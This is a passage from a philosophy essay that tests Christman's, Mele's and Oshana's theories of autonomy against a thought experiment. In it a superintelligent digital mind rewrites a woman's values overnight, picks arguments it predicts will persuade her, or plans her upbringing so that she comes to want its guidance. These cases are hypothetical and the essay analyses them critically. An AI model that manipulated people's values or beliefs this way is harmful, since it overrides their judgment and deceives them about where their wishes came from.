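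But earlier selves can also object to good processes. In the same article Christman describes a woman whose culture taught her that women should be humble domestic companions to their husbands, however abusive the husbands are. She then moves to a society where women have many opportunities, and turns a deaf ear to anyone who suggests that she use them. Suppose that a friend nevertheless keeps arguing with her, and that after several years she comes to want a life of her own. At the start she might well have resisted this process, because she thought it wrong for women to question such things. If her earlier self were the judge, her new independence would not be autonomous. (Christman could reply that her upbringing inhibited her reflection, but his conditions disqualify a lack of resistance that has such causes, and say nothing about resistance that does.)

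Asking Ana during the edit is the least promising option. If the edit takes several hours, the mind chooses when she stops objecting. It could remove her dislike of interference first, and she would then resist nothing else. The judge can avoid this trick by treating the whole night as one process and asking whether Ana would have resisted the first step, but that amounts to asking Ana as she was before the edit.

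The later Ana is the natural judge of an upbringing, since there was no earlier adult to consult, but she is a poor judge of the overnight edit. Weimer objects that a person's present mental structure determines how she would respond to learning her history. He thinks this will cause trouble for Christman's test in the case of "psychological twins", two people with exactly similar minds, one of whom developed hers in the ordinary way while a manipulator implanted the other's. The objection is not decisive as it stands, because the twins would be considering different histories, and the same temperament might accept one and reject the other. But this reply works only if their temperament includes some objection to manipulation, and the manipulator decides whether it does.

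Christman's idea of a diachronic practical identity looks as if it might help. On the first morning, Ana has wanted to stop running her own affairs for only a few hours, after decades of running them. If her identity consists of the values that have organised her life as a whole, the mind's one night of work has barely changed it, and the new wish fits it badly. The mind cannot avoid this problem by giving her false memories, because the imagined reflection is based on an adequate account of her past.

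But Ana still has to interpret that past, and as Rodríguez Apólito observes, even reflection on a whole biography takes place at a particular time. Christman requires that she not feel and judge that the wish has no place in an acceptable life story, but an edited Ana can easily tell a story that has a place for it. She might say that she spent her thirties exhausted by choices and that the mind finally relieved her of them. Religious converts tell similar stories, and most people accept that the converts' new values are their own.

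Christman's test faces a further difficulty when it is applied over a long period. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, points out that Christman judges autonomy with respect to one trait at one time, and treats a person's autonomy over longer periods as the sum of such judgments. After twenty years of guidance, the values that organise Ana's life will include many that the mind gave her, and her wish will fit them well. The wish could then fail the test on the first morning and pass it twenty years later, although nobody had given her any new reason to accept it. Some people will find this reasonable, because we do let people grow into changes they never chose. Others will think the wish passes only because the mind has had enough time to change her other values.

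A judge could require that neither the earlier nor the later Ana reject what happened. Under this rule, the overnight edit fails and the agreed change passes for as long as Ana is happy with it. But the rule would also deny autonomy to the woman who learned to want a life of her own, and to any convert who would have fought her conversion at the start. Instead of asking either Ana, the judge could ask how a sensible person would react to such a history. Quante argues that the standard for an imagined reflection must come either from the individual's own psychology or from general assumptions about what is plausible. A standard taken from Ana's psychology can produce the wrong answer if that psychology is damaged. If the judge relies on general assumptions, the question is no longer about Ana in particular, which was the purpose of Christman's theory.

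### Contentment with the true story

The hardest case for Christman is a superintelligence that anticipates his test. It rewrites Ana's desire, her endorsement of that desire, her standards, and how she feels about having been rewritten. When her friend finds the records of that night and shows them to her, Ana reads them carefully and is glad it happened. She is just as glad a week later and a year later.

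Christman saw the danger in 1991, in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* about Robert Young's view that a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire after learning about the processes behind it. Conditioning that survives the subject's learning about it, like that of Christman's hypnotist, would meet Young's standard. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, describes this as the standard objection to Christman's own theory, since effective manipulation will make people approve of the manipulation as well as its results.

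Killmister thinks the objection is mostly misguided. Her example is Meredith, who decides to have breast implants after her older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. If Meredith has absorbed only some patriarchal norms, she can criticise them from the standpoint of her other values, and if she still holds them afterwards, they have plausibly become hers. If other people instilled every value she has, those values make up her self. Someone who still refuses to accept her judgment must believe in a true self that existed before society influenced it, which few of Christman's critics want to do.

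This argument, like Cyr's about first free acts, defends the designed upbringing better than it defends the overnight edit. We can doubt the edited Ana's judgment without believing in a self untouched by society, because the earlier Ana was as socialised as anyone else. We also can't count on her remaining values to correct the new ones, as Meredith's might. The mind left Ana her memories and many of her tastes, but it rewrote the standards she would use to judge whether her wish fits those memories and tastes.

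So the contented Ana meets all of Christman's 2009 conditions except, perhaps, the requirement that nothing distort her reflection. Her wish passes his test unless her reflection is distorted.

### Whether distortion can be defined without assuming autonomy

Christman's early version treats distortion as a matter of psychological fact. Drugs and emotional stress can cloud a person's normal ability to reflect, and researchers can establish this without any theory of autonomy. In 2009 he wrote of factors that "we independently know" prevent minimal self-understanding, a wording Killmister quotes. The word "independently" suggests that he wanted to avoid a circular definition. He does avoid one, but his definition is too narrow to cover Ana. She is calm, educated and fully informed about the edit, and she probably understands her own motives better than most people understand theirs.

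Baumann describes a check that Christman proposed for the same purpose. A person's reflection is acceptable only if she can realistically imagine choosing otherwise, if she were in a position to sincerely value the alternative. This would identify someone whose upbringing had left her unable to imagine another life. Ana lived another life and can describe it in detail, so she easily passes.

Christman gives a broader definition in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, where he excludes factors that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". The edit is clearly such a factor, but so are many ordinary ones, such as a father's love for his daughter, which nothing he learned about its origins would make him disown. Christman also requires that reflection give similar results under a variety of conditions, so he cannot object to an answer just because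 it is predictable. Restricting the rule to results that somebody deliberately guaranteed would allow the father's love, but it would count against a woman whose parents successfully raised her to hate cruelty.

Christman also mentions manipulation when he describes distortion, but Killmister complains that he never defines it. If manipulation is influence that undermines autonomy, the theory is circular. We could instead say that a person's reflection is distorted if somebody replaced her standards without giving her a chance to assess the new ones. This definition covers the version of Ana who is content, and it doesn't mention autonomy. But it makes her wish non-autonomous because of what happened that night, whatever she would feel about it, so her imagined reaction to her history no longer decides anything. Quante makes a similar point about people whose contentment an observer traces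 to some disturbing factor, where he says that non-alienation is not the deciding factor. Mele accepts this consequence in his own theory, on which the way a manipulated person acquired her outlook disqualifies her later approval.

The definition also relies on an unstated judgment. Everyone acquires their first standards as a small child, without a chance to assess them, and Christman does not want to say that everyone's reflection is distorted. A defender therefore has to explain why replacing an adult's standards is worse than giving a child her first ones. The obvious explanation is that the adult's old standards were her own, but what makes standards a person's own is the question the theory was supposed to answer. It seems Christman can define distortion independently of autonomy only if he limits it to damaged capacities, and the content Ana's capacities are undamaged.

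Christman might reply that no list of bad processes could be right for everybody. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, he wrote that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he could imagine someone who autonomously wanted her choices formed that way. Killmister finds this hard to reconcile with his including an objective clause about distortion at all. The reply does explain why the agreed change is acceptable, but it doesn't cover the overnight edit, because Ana had not wanted her choices formed that way beforehand.

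Baumann also asks whether the clause brings in requirements about how people should live. Christman's examples of distortion include denying someone all education and systematically punishing her for showing curiosity about alternatives. If a community treats its women this way, the theory will tend to count them as lacking autonomy even when they are content, although Christman meant it to be neutral between ways of life. Most readers will accept this result, but it suggests that Christman relies on some prior idea of the conditions in which people can think for themselves.

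### Quante on degrees of alienation

Even when nothing distorts Ana's reflection, a judge needs to know how strongly she must reject her wish before it fails the test. Quante argues that Christman never settles this. Sometimes Christman seems to mean by alienation only that a person does not wholeheartedly accept a trait. At other times he writes of deep alienation, which Quante understands as a rejection so vehement that it destroys the person's ability to function as one person.

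A person who neither wholeheartedly endorses a trait nor feels deeply alienated from it may mildly approve of it, mildly reject it, consider it unimportant or leave the question open. Frankfurt and Christman agree about the extremes, but Quante objects that Christman argues as though rejecting Frankfurt's extreme demand were enough to establish his own minimal one.

Suppose a less thorough edit leaves Ana able to dislike her wish. When she learns the truth, she considers the wish a blemish and would prefer to be without it, but she still gets on with her day and follows the mind's advice. If any degree of alienation makes a wish fail Christman's test, hers fails, but so do many traits of ordinary people, and his theory becomes as demanding as the one he criticised. If only deep alienation counts, her wish passes, even though the mind put it there and she would rather not have it. Quante thinks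 this second reading is more charitable but too permissive, since it excludes little short of a massive psychological defect.

Some of Christman's remarks suggest an intermediate reading. He writes of being actively derisive of a trait and wanting to resist it, and someone could feel that way about a wish without breaking down. But in the same passage he says that an alienated person cannot present a minimally settled sense of herself to others, which is much closer to a breakdown. He gives no criterion for cases in between, and an engineer who could not make Ana like her wish would only have to keep her dislike below the threshold for alienation.

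Quante also questions whether disapproving of a trait counts against a person's autonomy in the first place. Someone who examines a trait and judges it bad is using her capacity to evaluate herself. If her autonomy suffers, he thinks, the cause is the judgment's effect on her ability to act. This would excuse Ana's mild dislike but does not by itself explain what is wrong with the overnight edit, which leaves her able to evaluate herself and to act. (Quante would presume that people are autonomous until somebody gives a specific reason for doubt, and the edit might be such a reason.)

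### Mistaken passes and failures

The Ana who is content is the clearest case of a wish that passes the test when it should not. One sign of the mistake is that her attitude stays the same whichever history she hears. A judge could ask her to suppose that a company had paid for the edit, or that the mind had meant to harm her. If no story would make her reconsider, asking her to consider the history doesn't test her wish. This isn't proof, because the loving father would be equally unmoved. Stronger evidence would be letters from the week before the edit showing that she would have fought it, if nothing except the edit explains why she stopped objecting.

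The test can also approve a preference that the person has never examined. A review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that imagined reflection is too weak a requirement, because people could spend their lives in "the deepest dogmatic slumber" and still count as fully autonomous. The reviewer thinks some actual reflection is necessary. The reviewer adds that if imagined reflection is enough, other people can decide on someone's behalf that she is autonomous, which fits badly with Christman's emphasis on letting people speak for themselves. In Ana's case, the best forecast of what she would think might come from the mind that changed her.

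The test can also err in the other direction, when a person recoils from the history of a trait that is still her own. Rodríguez Apólito reports Christman's example of a woman who enjoys playing the piano and has forgotten that the man who taught her also abused her as a child. Christman says that she is not autonomous in her playing, because she would feel acutely alienated from it if she remembered. That may be right if the abuse explains why she plays. But if she has played for thirty years because she loves music, her horror at the teacher seems a poor reason to deny that the playing is her own. Similarly, Ana might have formed her wish herself after a conversation with a man she now despises. If the thought of him disgusts her but she still has all her reasons for the wish, her disgust is evidence only about the man.

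A person may also reject a desire by standards that are less her own than the desire is. Christman's example is Thomas Hardy's Jude, who loves his cousin Sue while still married to Arabella. Jude's religious upbringing makes him feel bound to his wife, so on reflection he mistakes his love for a friend's concern, even though he breaks into cold sweats at the thought of Sue leaving. Reflection alienates him from what he most deeply wants. Christman replies that his test takes the person's own point of view and does not require accurate self-knowledge. He argues that in politics we should respect people by letting them speak for their values, whether or not they know themselves well. This is a reasonable view of politics, but the test still gives the wrong answer about Jude's love. Similarly, if Ana's parents had taught her that needing help is shameful, she could disown a wish for guidance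 that she had formed by herself. As with Jude, the mistake would show in feelings and conduct that kept contradicting her judgment.

Finally, the requirement of stable results can count against someone who is undecided. Non-alienation was meant to leave room for ambivalence, and it does so for a person whose mixed feelings stay mixed. But Baumann notes that, on Christman's theory, a person whose attitude to a trait keeps changing from one situation to another is not autonomous with respect to it. Suppose that, in the case of unused power, Ana repudiates her wish whenever one of her own decisions turns out well and welcomes it again after a bad one. Her wish fails the test, while the wish of the edited Ana, who gives the same answer every day, passes. Yet the undecided Ana is responding to evidence about how well she runs her own life, which is a reason to trust her reflection.

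## Mele's test of whether the person's own judgment was bypassed

Christman's test depends on how Ana would react to her history, and a superintelligence that can alter Ana's mind can also alter that reaction. Alfred Mele's theory is harder to defeat in this way because it doesn't depend on her reaction. Mele asks whether Ana actually acquired the desire through her own capacity to assess and control her attitudes, or in a way that bypassed that capacity.

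### Sally and Chuck

Mele argues from pairs of people who now have the same values but acquired them differently. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes the best-known pair. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but wasn't wholeheartedly behind it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted, and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally went to bed as one of the kindest people on earth, with values that left no room for even a desire to do anyone serious harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased those values and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

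Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not. Nothing in their minds at the time seems to explain this, since they have similar values and may be equally good at deliberating. Mele concludes that the explanation lies in their pasts. (Frankfurt, who accepts that manipulated people can be responsible, denies that there is anything to explain.)

Horror at the murder may bias our judgment of Sally, but Mele also has gentler cases. Cyr retells one in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth has concluded, after years of careful thought, that long days in the office would ruin the life she values. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values and remove all competing ones. Beth now stays into the evening to review a manuscript.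 She harms nobody, but her new devotion to work hardly seems her own. Like Ana after the overnight edit, she now embraces a harmless way of life that she had considered and rejected.

### The conditions of 1995

In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele holds that a person does not have an attitude autonomously if she is compelled to have it. He uses "compelled" in a technical sense. According to Weimer, it is enough for compulsion that:

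1. she acquired the attitude in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values rationally;
2. the bypassing left her practically unable to shed the attitude;
3. she did not arrange or perform the bypassing herself;
4. she neither has nor used to have other attitudes that would support her identifying with this one, not counting any that she cannot shed and that came from bypassing she did not ask for.

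A person is practically unable to shed an attitude if she cannot bring about the conditions in which she could give it up, and those conditions will not arise on their own. Mele's example is a devoted father who cannot stop caring about his children. He might stop if the CIA convinced him that his children would flourish only if he did, but he can't arrange that and it isn't going to happen. His love is still his own, because it did not come from bypassing his judgment.

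Bypassing a person's judgment is not enough by itself to undermine their autonomy either. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, notes that some critics attribute the view that it is enough to Mele, although he explicitly rejects it. Bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar can affect what people want without engaging their judgment, but they still govern themselves. Mele imagines Carl, who has given up snacks for six months and occasionally gives in to an urge. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that cause about one extra urge a day, which Carl can always resist and gives in to about one time in twenty. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the manipulator caused the urge.

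### Ana after the overnight edit

Ana's wish fails Mele's test because the mind wrote it while she slept, she did not arrange this, and her new standards give her no motive to get rid of it. The fourth condition matters most here because it also disqualifies her endorsement of the wish, a safeguard Christman's test lacked. However many layers of approval the mind adds, including gladness at having been edited, none of them counts in the wish's favour if the same edit produced them and she cannot get rid of them.

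An engineer might still try to get around the fourth condition by pointing to attitudes Ana probably always had that favour guidance, such as a fear of mistakes or a respect for experts. But if any support at all is enough, the mind could find some in nearly anybody. A more sensible test is whether her earlier attitudes, taken together, would have led her to identify with the wish. They would not have, since she had the same fears for years and ran her own affairs anyway.

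The engineer might also leave Ana able to give up the wish whenever she judged it best, while making sure that she never would. Mele gives weight to such an ability. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) discusses Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and can shed any of them. He does not claim that such a being is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she may have her values autonomously from her first moment.

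His later work on free action and responsibility closes much of this gap. It concerns people whose values had for years kept them from even wanting to do a certain thing, until somebody suddenly and radically changed those values without their consent. Such a person may still be able to refrain from doing the thing, but she does not do it freely if that ability depends only on new values radically unlike the old ones. Ana's ability to give up her wish would depend on standards the mind wrote, so it would not make her free in acting on the wish.

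This condition covers only stark cases. It would not apply if Ana had sometimes felt tempted to let someone else decide. It also would not clearly apply if the mind made one tiny change every night for five years, each as minor as one of Carl's extra urges. Mele offers the condition as only one way of being unfree, so Ana could still be unfree in these cases. A judge would do better to add up the small changes than to assess each night separately.

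Ana's wish could still become her own after the edit. In De Marco's adaptation of a story by Mele, scientists give Paul, a selfish father, a good father's values overnight. Paul has always valued his own happiness above all, and the scientists leave that value unchanged. Within a year he learns that his children's welfare makes him happiest, which gives him a reason of his own to embrace his new values. The same could happen to Ana if she finds that guidance leaves her more time for music, which she has always loved. This standard is more demanding than Christman's test, which the wish might eventually pass just because the mind had changed the rest of her values to match. But a mind that can plan ahead could choose which of her old values to leave in place. And if it replaced every value she would use to evaluate the wish, hers would be what De Marco calls a hard case of regaining freedom,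 for which nobody has a fully developed solution.

### Consent and prediction

Ana's wish may pass the test after the change she agreed to, because the 1995 conditions allow bypassing that the person arranged and the later condition allows manipulation she consented to. De Marco applies the same idea to criminal offenders. Forcing a brain treatment on an offender may make some of his later acts unfree, but the same treatment need not do so if he wants it and validly consents.

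Ana's consent does not settle whether the wish remains hers, a point Mele pressed against Christman's first theory in 1993. Weimer observes that Mele's 1995 conditions do not capture this point, because they disqualify only attitudes that came from bypassing. Weimer adds that a person must stay able and disposed to reconsider an attitude when important new evidence appears. He imagines Martin Luther learning, the night before he defended his views at the Diet of Worms, that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages those views relied on. If Luther could not take this in, we might doubt that he still controlled his convictions. Similarly, if the mind's decisions began to ruin Ana's life and she could not notice, she would no longer have her wish autonomously, even though she had asked for it.

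The selected arguments seem to pass Mele's test easily, because each influences Ana through her own reasoning. De Marco imagines a teaching technique that reforms offenders whom nobody could reform before, by engaging their capacities for control. A theory like Mele's does not count this as undermining their freedom, however much they change. So the mind's influence is not objectionable just because it is powerful.

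However, the mind can predict how Ana will respond to each argument, perhaps precisely enough to fix the outcome. A predictable choice can still be her own, as when her oldest friend knows which film she will pick. The difficulty is that the mind uses its predictions to choose its arguments. If Ana were going to find one argument weak, the mind would choose another. Her judgment then affects which arguments she hears but not what she ends up wanting. In that sense, her passing Mele's test means little, because his conditions require that her judgment be engaged but not that it be able to change the result.

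One might object that good teachers do the same. A teacher tries one explanation after another until a child sees that seven eights are fifty-six, and the child's belief is still her own. But the teacher would have taught a different answer if that answer had been correct. So if the mind would have led Ana to the same wish even if the reasons for it had been much worse, her reasoning was just the means by which the mind got its result. If the mind would instead have argued against the wish, its skill at prediction does not count against her.

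Mele could try to count this as bypassing, since the capacities he lists include identifying with values after informed reflection. A mind that hides half the considerations from Ana for years might bypass that capacity without touching her brain. But most people have never heard half the considerations against their values, so on this reading nearly everybody's autonomy would be in doubt.

### Diana, Ernie and Professor Plum

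The designed upbringing shows the limit of Mele's test. A newborn has no values to overwrite and no developed capacity to assess new ones, so the superintelligence has nothing to bypass. At fourteen, Ana can judge some of the influences on her, and hypnotising her would count as bypassing her judgment. But if the superintelligence uses only schools, books and well-chosen friends, she forms her wish much as other people form theirs.

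Mele requires that a person lack a certain kind of history, but not that she have any particular kind, because a being like Athena, with no past at all, might still be responsible for her first act. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do require a particular kind of history, in which a person has come to see herself, on the basis of evidence, as someone whose choices have effects and who is a fair target for praise and blame. Their requirement would not exclude the designed upbringing either, because Ana would learn these things as any child does.

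Mele also invented a purer case of design, set in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Diana, a goddess who knows that state and those laws, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. De Marco and Cyr compare him with Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote was conceived in the ordinary way. Many people feel that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, or is less responsible than Bernie. Bypassing cannot explain this reaction, because Diana finished her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass.

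Derk Pereboom uses a series of such cases to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. In all four cases, which Moore (2024) describes in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. He wants to kill White, identifies with that desire, and would have responded to strong enough reasons not to.

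| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly | Closest version of Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates | Overnight edit |
| 2 | Neuroscientists program him at the start of his life | Designed upbringing |
| 3 | His community trains him rigorously | Designed upbringing, with people in place of the mind |
| 4 | Ordinary genes and surroundings in a deterministic world | Unused power |

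In an earlier version of the first case, the neuroscientists could produce Plum's every state from moment to moment. Critics objected that this undermined his agency altogether, so Pereboom revised the case so that the neuroscientists press a button once and then leave Plum to act. He argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determine his decision in every case. If determinism is true and the same reasoning applies to autonomy, then nobody's wishes are their own, including Ana's when the mind leaves her alone.

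### Accepting the result or finding a difference

Michael McKenna uses "hard-line reply" for accepting that the manipulated person is responsible, and "soft-line reply" for seeking a relevant difference between him and ordinary people.

McKenna takes the hard line, starting from the last of Pereboom's four cases. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, she should also be open to his being responsible in the first. In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer replaces the goddess Diana with a couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. Thirty years later their son, also named Ernie, does just what Diana's Ernie does. If John and Mary's son can be responsible for this, it is hard to see why Diana's plan should excuse her Ernie, who has the same genes and the same life.

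Hard-liners often add that we should consider Plum's point of view, since he weighs his reasons like anyone else and may feel pride or remorse afterwards. But Ana's point of view is poor evidence about whether her wish is her own, because the overnight edit was meant to make everything seem normal to her. Moore argues against the hard line with a series of cases. In the first, a mad scientist controls only Plum's arm, making it shoot White when Plum has no wish to kill anyone, and everyone agrees that Plum is not responsible. In each later case the scientist intervenes at an earlier step in the process that leads to the shooting, until he is manipulating Plum's brain. Moore thinks that Plum is therefore also innocent in the last case. A hard-liner could answer that there is an important change when Plum starts to act on a desire he has. This is a fair answer about responsibility, but it does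 not show that the desire is his own.

Cyr's view falls between the two replies. He holds that manipulation reduces freedom without removing it, so the manipulated Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann. Similarly, he holds that a despicable man who does a good deed after a sudden religious conversion deserves some credit, but less than someone who had worked to become good.

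Defenders of the soft line can cite Stephen Kearns's dilemma for Pereboom's kind of argument. If the manipulation makes Plum unfree, he differs from ordinary people, whom nobody manipulated. If something else does, the argument shouldn't need a manipulator, and we should feel just as sure that ordinary people in a deterministic world are unfree, which most of us don't. But the dilemma doesn't identify the difference between Plum and ordinary people, and critics of the soft line expect that whatever difference is proposed, somebody will invent a manipulation case without it, as Mele did with Ernie.

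One can also take the soft line on some cases and the hard line on others. Fischer holds that Ernie is responsible but Sally is not. This fits Mele's test well, because only Sally had values of her own to overwrite. Anyone who takes this position must accept that a woman whose character a superintelligence planned in every detail can be as autonomous as her neighbours.

### Whether the manipulator's intentions matter

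People who can't accept this may prefer a manipulator-focused view, on which the victim lacks freedom because she was subject to another agent's will. Gideon Yaffe, who gives one of the more detailed versions, compares two people who grow up confined to a dark room and become entirely docile. One had a captor who wanted to make him docile, and the other was confined by bad luck. The captor monitors his victim and would have steered him back toward docility if he had begun to develop differently, whereas the unlucky prisoner would have become a different person. Yaffe concludes that the captor leaves his victim with fewer possible lives than bad luck does.

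Mele's test gives no reason to object to two of Ana's cases, because neither the mind that selects arguments nor the mind that designs her upbringing bypassed her judgment. Yaffe can object that both minds would have changed their methods if she had been turning out differently.

De Marco and Cyr raise two problems for Yaffe's view. First, a manipulator can die as soon as the work is done, and the victim seems no freer for it. Yaffe's defenders might reply that someone as capable as Diana does all the necessary tracking in advance, when she makes her plan. Second, Frankfurt describes a man who acts on his own while someone waits to force him if he wavers. The man seems responsible, though the would-be controller monitors him just as Yaffe's captor does. Likewise, if Ana formed her wish herself while a mind stood ready to correct her, Yaffe's view would imply that this readiness alone undermined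 her autonomy. To avoid this, the view would have to require that the manipulator actually helped to produce the desire.

Another difficult case is the gentle woman whose values were reversed by an electromagnetic storm. Mele can treat her just as he treats Sally, because a natural event can also bypass a person's capacities. On manipulator-focused views, nobody in the story is to blame for her condition, and defenders of these views are often willing to say that she is responsible.

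Suppose such a storm made exactly the changes to Ana's brain that the mind makes in the overnight edit. Her wish for guidance seems not to be her own in either case, since she had no more say in what the storm did, and it destroyed the same values. A view that considers only whether someone manipulated her would count the wish as her own after the storm but not after the edit. This view has some support, because the opposite of governing oneself is being governed by someone else, and a storm governs nobody. It also explains why Ana could resent the mind but not the weather. But we can account for that difference by saying that the mind has also wronged her, without concluding that the wish is her own after the storm.

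De Marco leaves open whether we have to choose between the two kinds of theory, and we don't need to choose in Ana's case. If she lost her values without any chance to assess the new ones, that is enough to make a wish not her own, whatever the cause. The manipulator's intentions can still matter when nothing was bypassed, as with the selected arguments, because they help to show whether her judgment could have led her to a different conclusion.

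### Lost autonomy or lost responsibility

De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's suspicion that doubts about a manipulated agent's responsibility are really doubts about the agent's autonomy. In *What Moral Responsibility is Not*, Fischer explains that responsibility and autonomy are easy to confuse because both involve identifying with the sources of one's actions, though autonomy requires a more robust kind of identification.

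Beth's case gives this some support. Nobody would blame her for reviewing a manuscript, but most of us still feel that she has lost something. Cyr would reply that we are doubting how much credit she deserves, which is also a matter of responsibility. But that feeling remains even if we set credit aside and ask only whether her way of life is her own.

If Fischer is right, the hard-line replies do not show that the edited Ana is autonomous, and our reaction to Sally is direct evidence that an overnight edit destroys autonomy. But by the same reasoning, our reaction to Ernie is evidence that he lacks autonomy too. Pereboom could then repeat his argument with "autonomous" in place of "responsible", and Fischer would have to explain why Diana's plan deprives Ernie of autonomy when a failed contraceptive would not have.

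## Oshana's test of who holds power over the person's life

Ana's wish for guidance can pass Mele's test even if a digital mind planned her whole childhood, because the test concerns only how the wish got into her mind. Marina Oshana thinks autonomy also depends on facts outside a person's mind. A judge who follows Oshana has to find out who actually decides where Ana lives and what work she does, and whether Ana could overrule them.

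### Power, authority and independence

Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argued against theories that consider only what goes on inside a person's head. She claimed that a person governs herself only if she also stands in certain relations to the people around her. Her 2006 book, *Personal Autonomy in Society*, treats autonomy as a global condition. An autonomous person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter to the direction of her life (Oshana, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

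In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Oshana explains that a self-governing person has both authority over herself and the power to act on it. A person can have one without the other. Suppose Ana has a legal right to refuse any flat the mind picks for her, but the mind controls her bank account and every landlord follows its instructions. She then has the authority to choose her home but lacks the power to do so.

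Garnett (2014), in *The Autonomous Life*, counts seven requirements in Oshana's book. Between them, they demand that a person:

- is rational and can reflect critically on her values, which she would affirm as important;
- formed those values without coercion;
- respects herself;
- controls her choices, her actions and her will;
- can choose among a range of feasible options;
- is substantively independent, meaning that her social position protects her from arbitrary interference by others.

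Most of these conditions resemble ones that Dworkin or Christman impose. Substantive independence most distinguishes Oshana's account, and her understanding of it follows Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On that theory, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her whenever he pleases, even if he never does.

### The contented slave and the woman who accepts subservience

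A contented slave may wholeheartedly want to serve his master, and Frankfurt would then say the desire is the slave's own. Oshana denies that the slave is autonomous, because his contentment gives him no power over where he sleeps or what he does tomorrow. She takes the same view of medieval serfs, whose lords controlled the routine parts of their lives.

In Thomas Hill's example, the Deferential Wife wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his. Hill thinks she fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Oshana writes that she lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient", and attributes this to her relations with her husband and the institutions of her society.

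Oshana's own example is the Taliban Woman, who lives in Afghanistan before 2001 and has embraced a subservient life because she believes the Quran requires it. She is psychologically healthy and has thought about her choice. But she may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children, needs a male relative's permission to travel, and knows that any show of independence would bring harsh punishment. Oshana concludes that she is not autonomous, since her plan of life continues only because somebody else wills it.

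The test gives the opposite result for a newly released prisoner who would like to go back to prison. Nobody now directs him, so he is autonomous if he meets the other conditions. Oshana also counts another of her characters, the Would-be Surrendered Woman, as autonomous. This character has control over her life but wishes she did not, and *Ghost-Written Lives* (Garnett, 2023) describes her as the Taliban Woman's mirror image.

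Herr, in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, objects that the Taliban Woman is largely imaginary. She cites research by Elaheh Rostami-Povey, who argues that the great majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban and the few who identified with its ideology gained status by enforcing it on others. This is a good reason not to treat the example as a portrait of Afghan women, but it matters less here because a superintelligence could produce the person Herr thinks hardly exists, someone who sincerely welcomes near-total subordination.

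### What the test can say about one preference

Oshana's test assesses whether a person is autonomous, but the dispute about Ana is over whether one of her preferences is her own. A slave has no control over his life, but that is no reason to deny that his preference for one song over another is his. Herr reports that Oshana allows something similar for the Taliban Woman, whose original decision to accept subservience might have been locally autonomous. Conversely, a rich and independent woman might have one desire that a hypnotist gave her. So even if Ana fails Oshana's test, her wish for guidance could still be her own.

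A judge who applied the condition about uncoerced values to Ana's wish alone would again have to decide which influences it excludes, because the condition is historical, like Dworkin's procedural independence. The rest of Oshana's theory is more useful for predicting what will happen to Ana if she gets what she wants. If the mind takes over her major decisions and she cannot take them back, she will no longer have power over her life, however she came to want this. She will keep that power if she leaves the city to farm, even if the mind wrote that wish while she slept.

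Ana does not lose her autonomy just by wanting guidance, as the released prisoner does not lose his by wanting to return to prison. (Herr also reports Oshana as saying that an autonomous person must not be disposed to put obstacles in her own way, which is hard to reconcile with the prisoner example.) Once Ana hands her decisions over, her autonomy depends on whether she can reverse the arrangement. If she can dismiss her adviser at any time, she remains in charge. But a legal right to dismiss the mind might not be enough. Krook imagines a future in which people who rely on an AI gradually lose the skill of deciding. After ten years, Ana might be free to choose her own job but not know how.

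### The five versions, with and without limits on the mind

In all five versions of the case, the digital mind could rewrite Ana at any time. If this ability alone deprives her of substantive independence, she fails Oshana's test in every version, including the one in which the mind never interfered with her. The verdicts differ only if something reliably prevents the mind from interfering in the future. The table assumes that Ana can take back control of her decisions whenever she likes and that she meets Oshana's other conditions.

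| Version | The mind can interfere at will | Enforceable limits now prevent interference |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight edit | Ana fails, both on independence and on how she formed her values | She still fails, because the edit produced her values |
| Selected arguments | She fails on independence | She passes unless choosing arguments for their effect counts as manipulation |
| Designed upbringing | She fails on independence | She passes unless planning her childhood counts as manipulation |
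| Agreed change | She fails on independence | She passes if her consent was free |
| Unused power | She fails on independence | She passes |

Under the new limits, the edited Ana fails Oshana's test only because it includes a historical condition about how people form their values. She would pass a purely social test on the first day of the limits, because she would have money, options and nobody with power over her, even though she would still want what the mind's overnight edit made her want.

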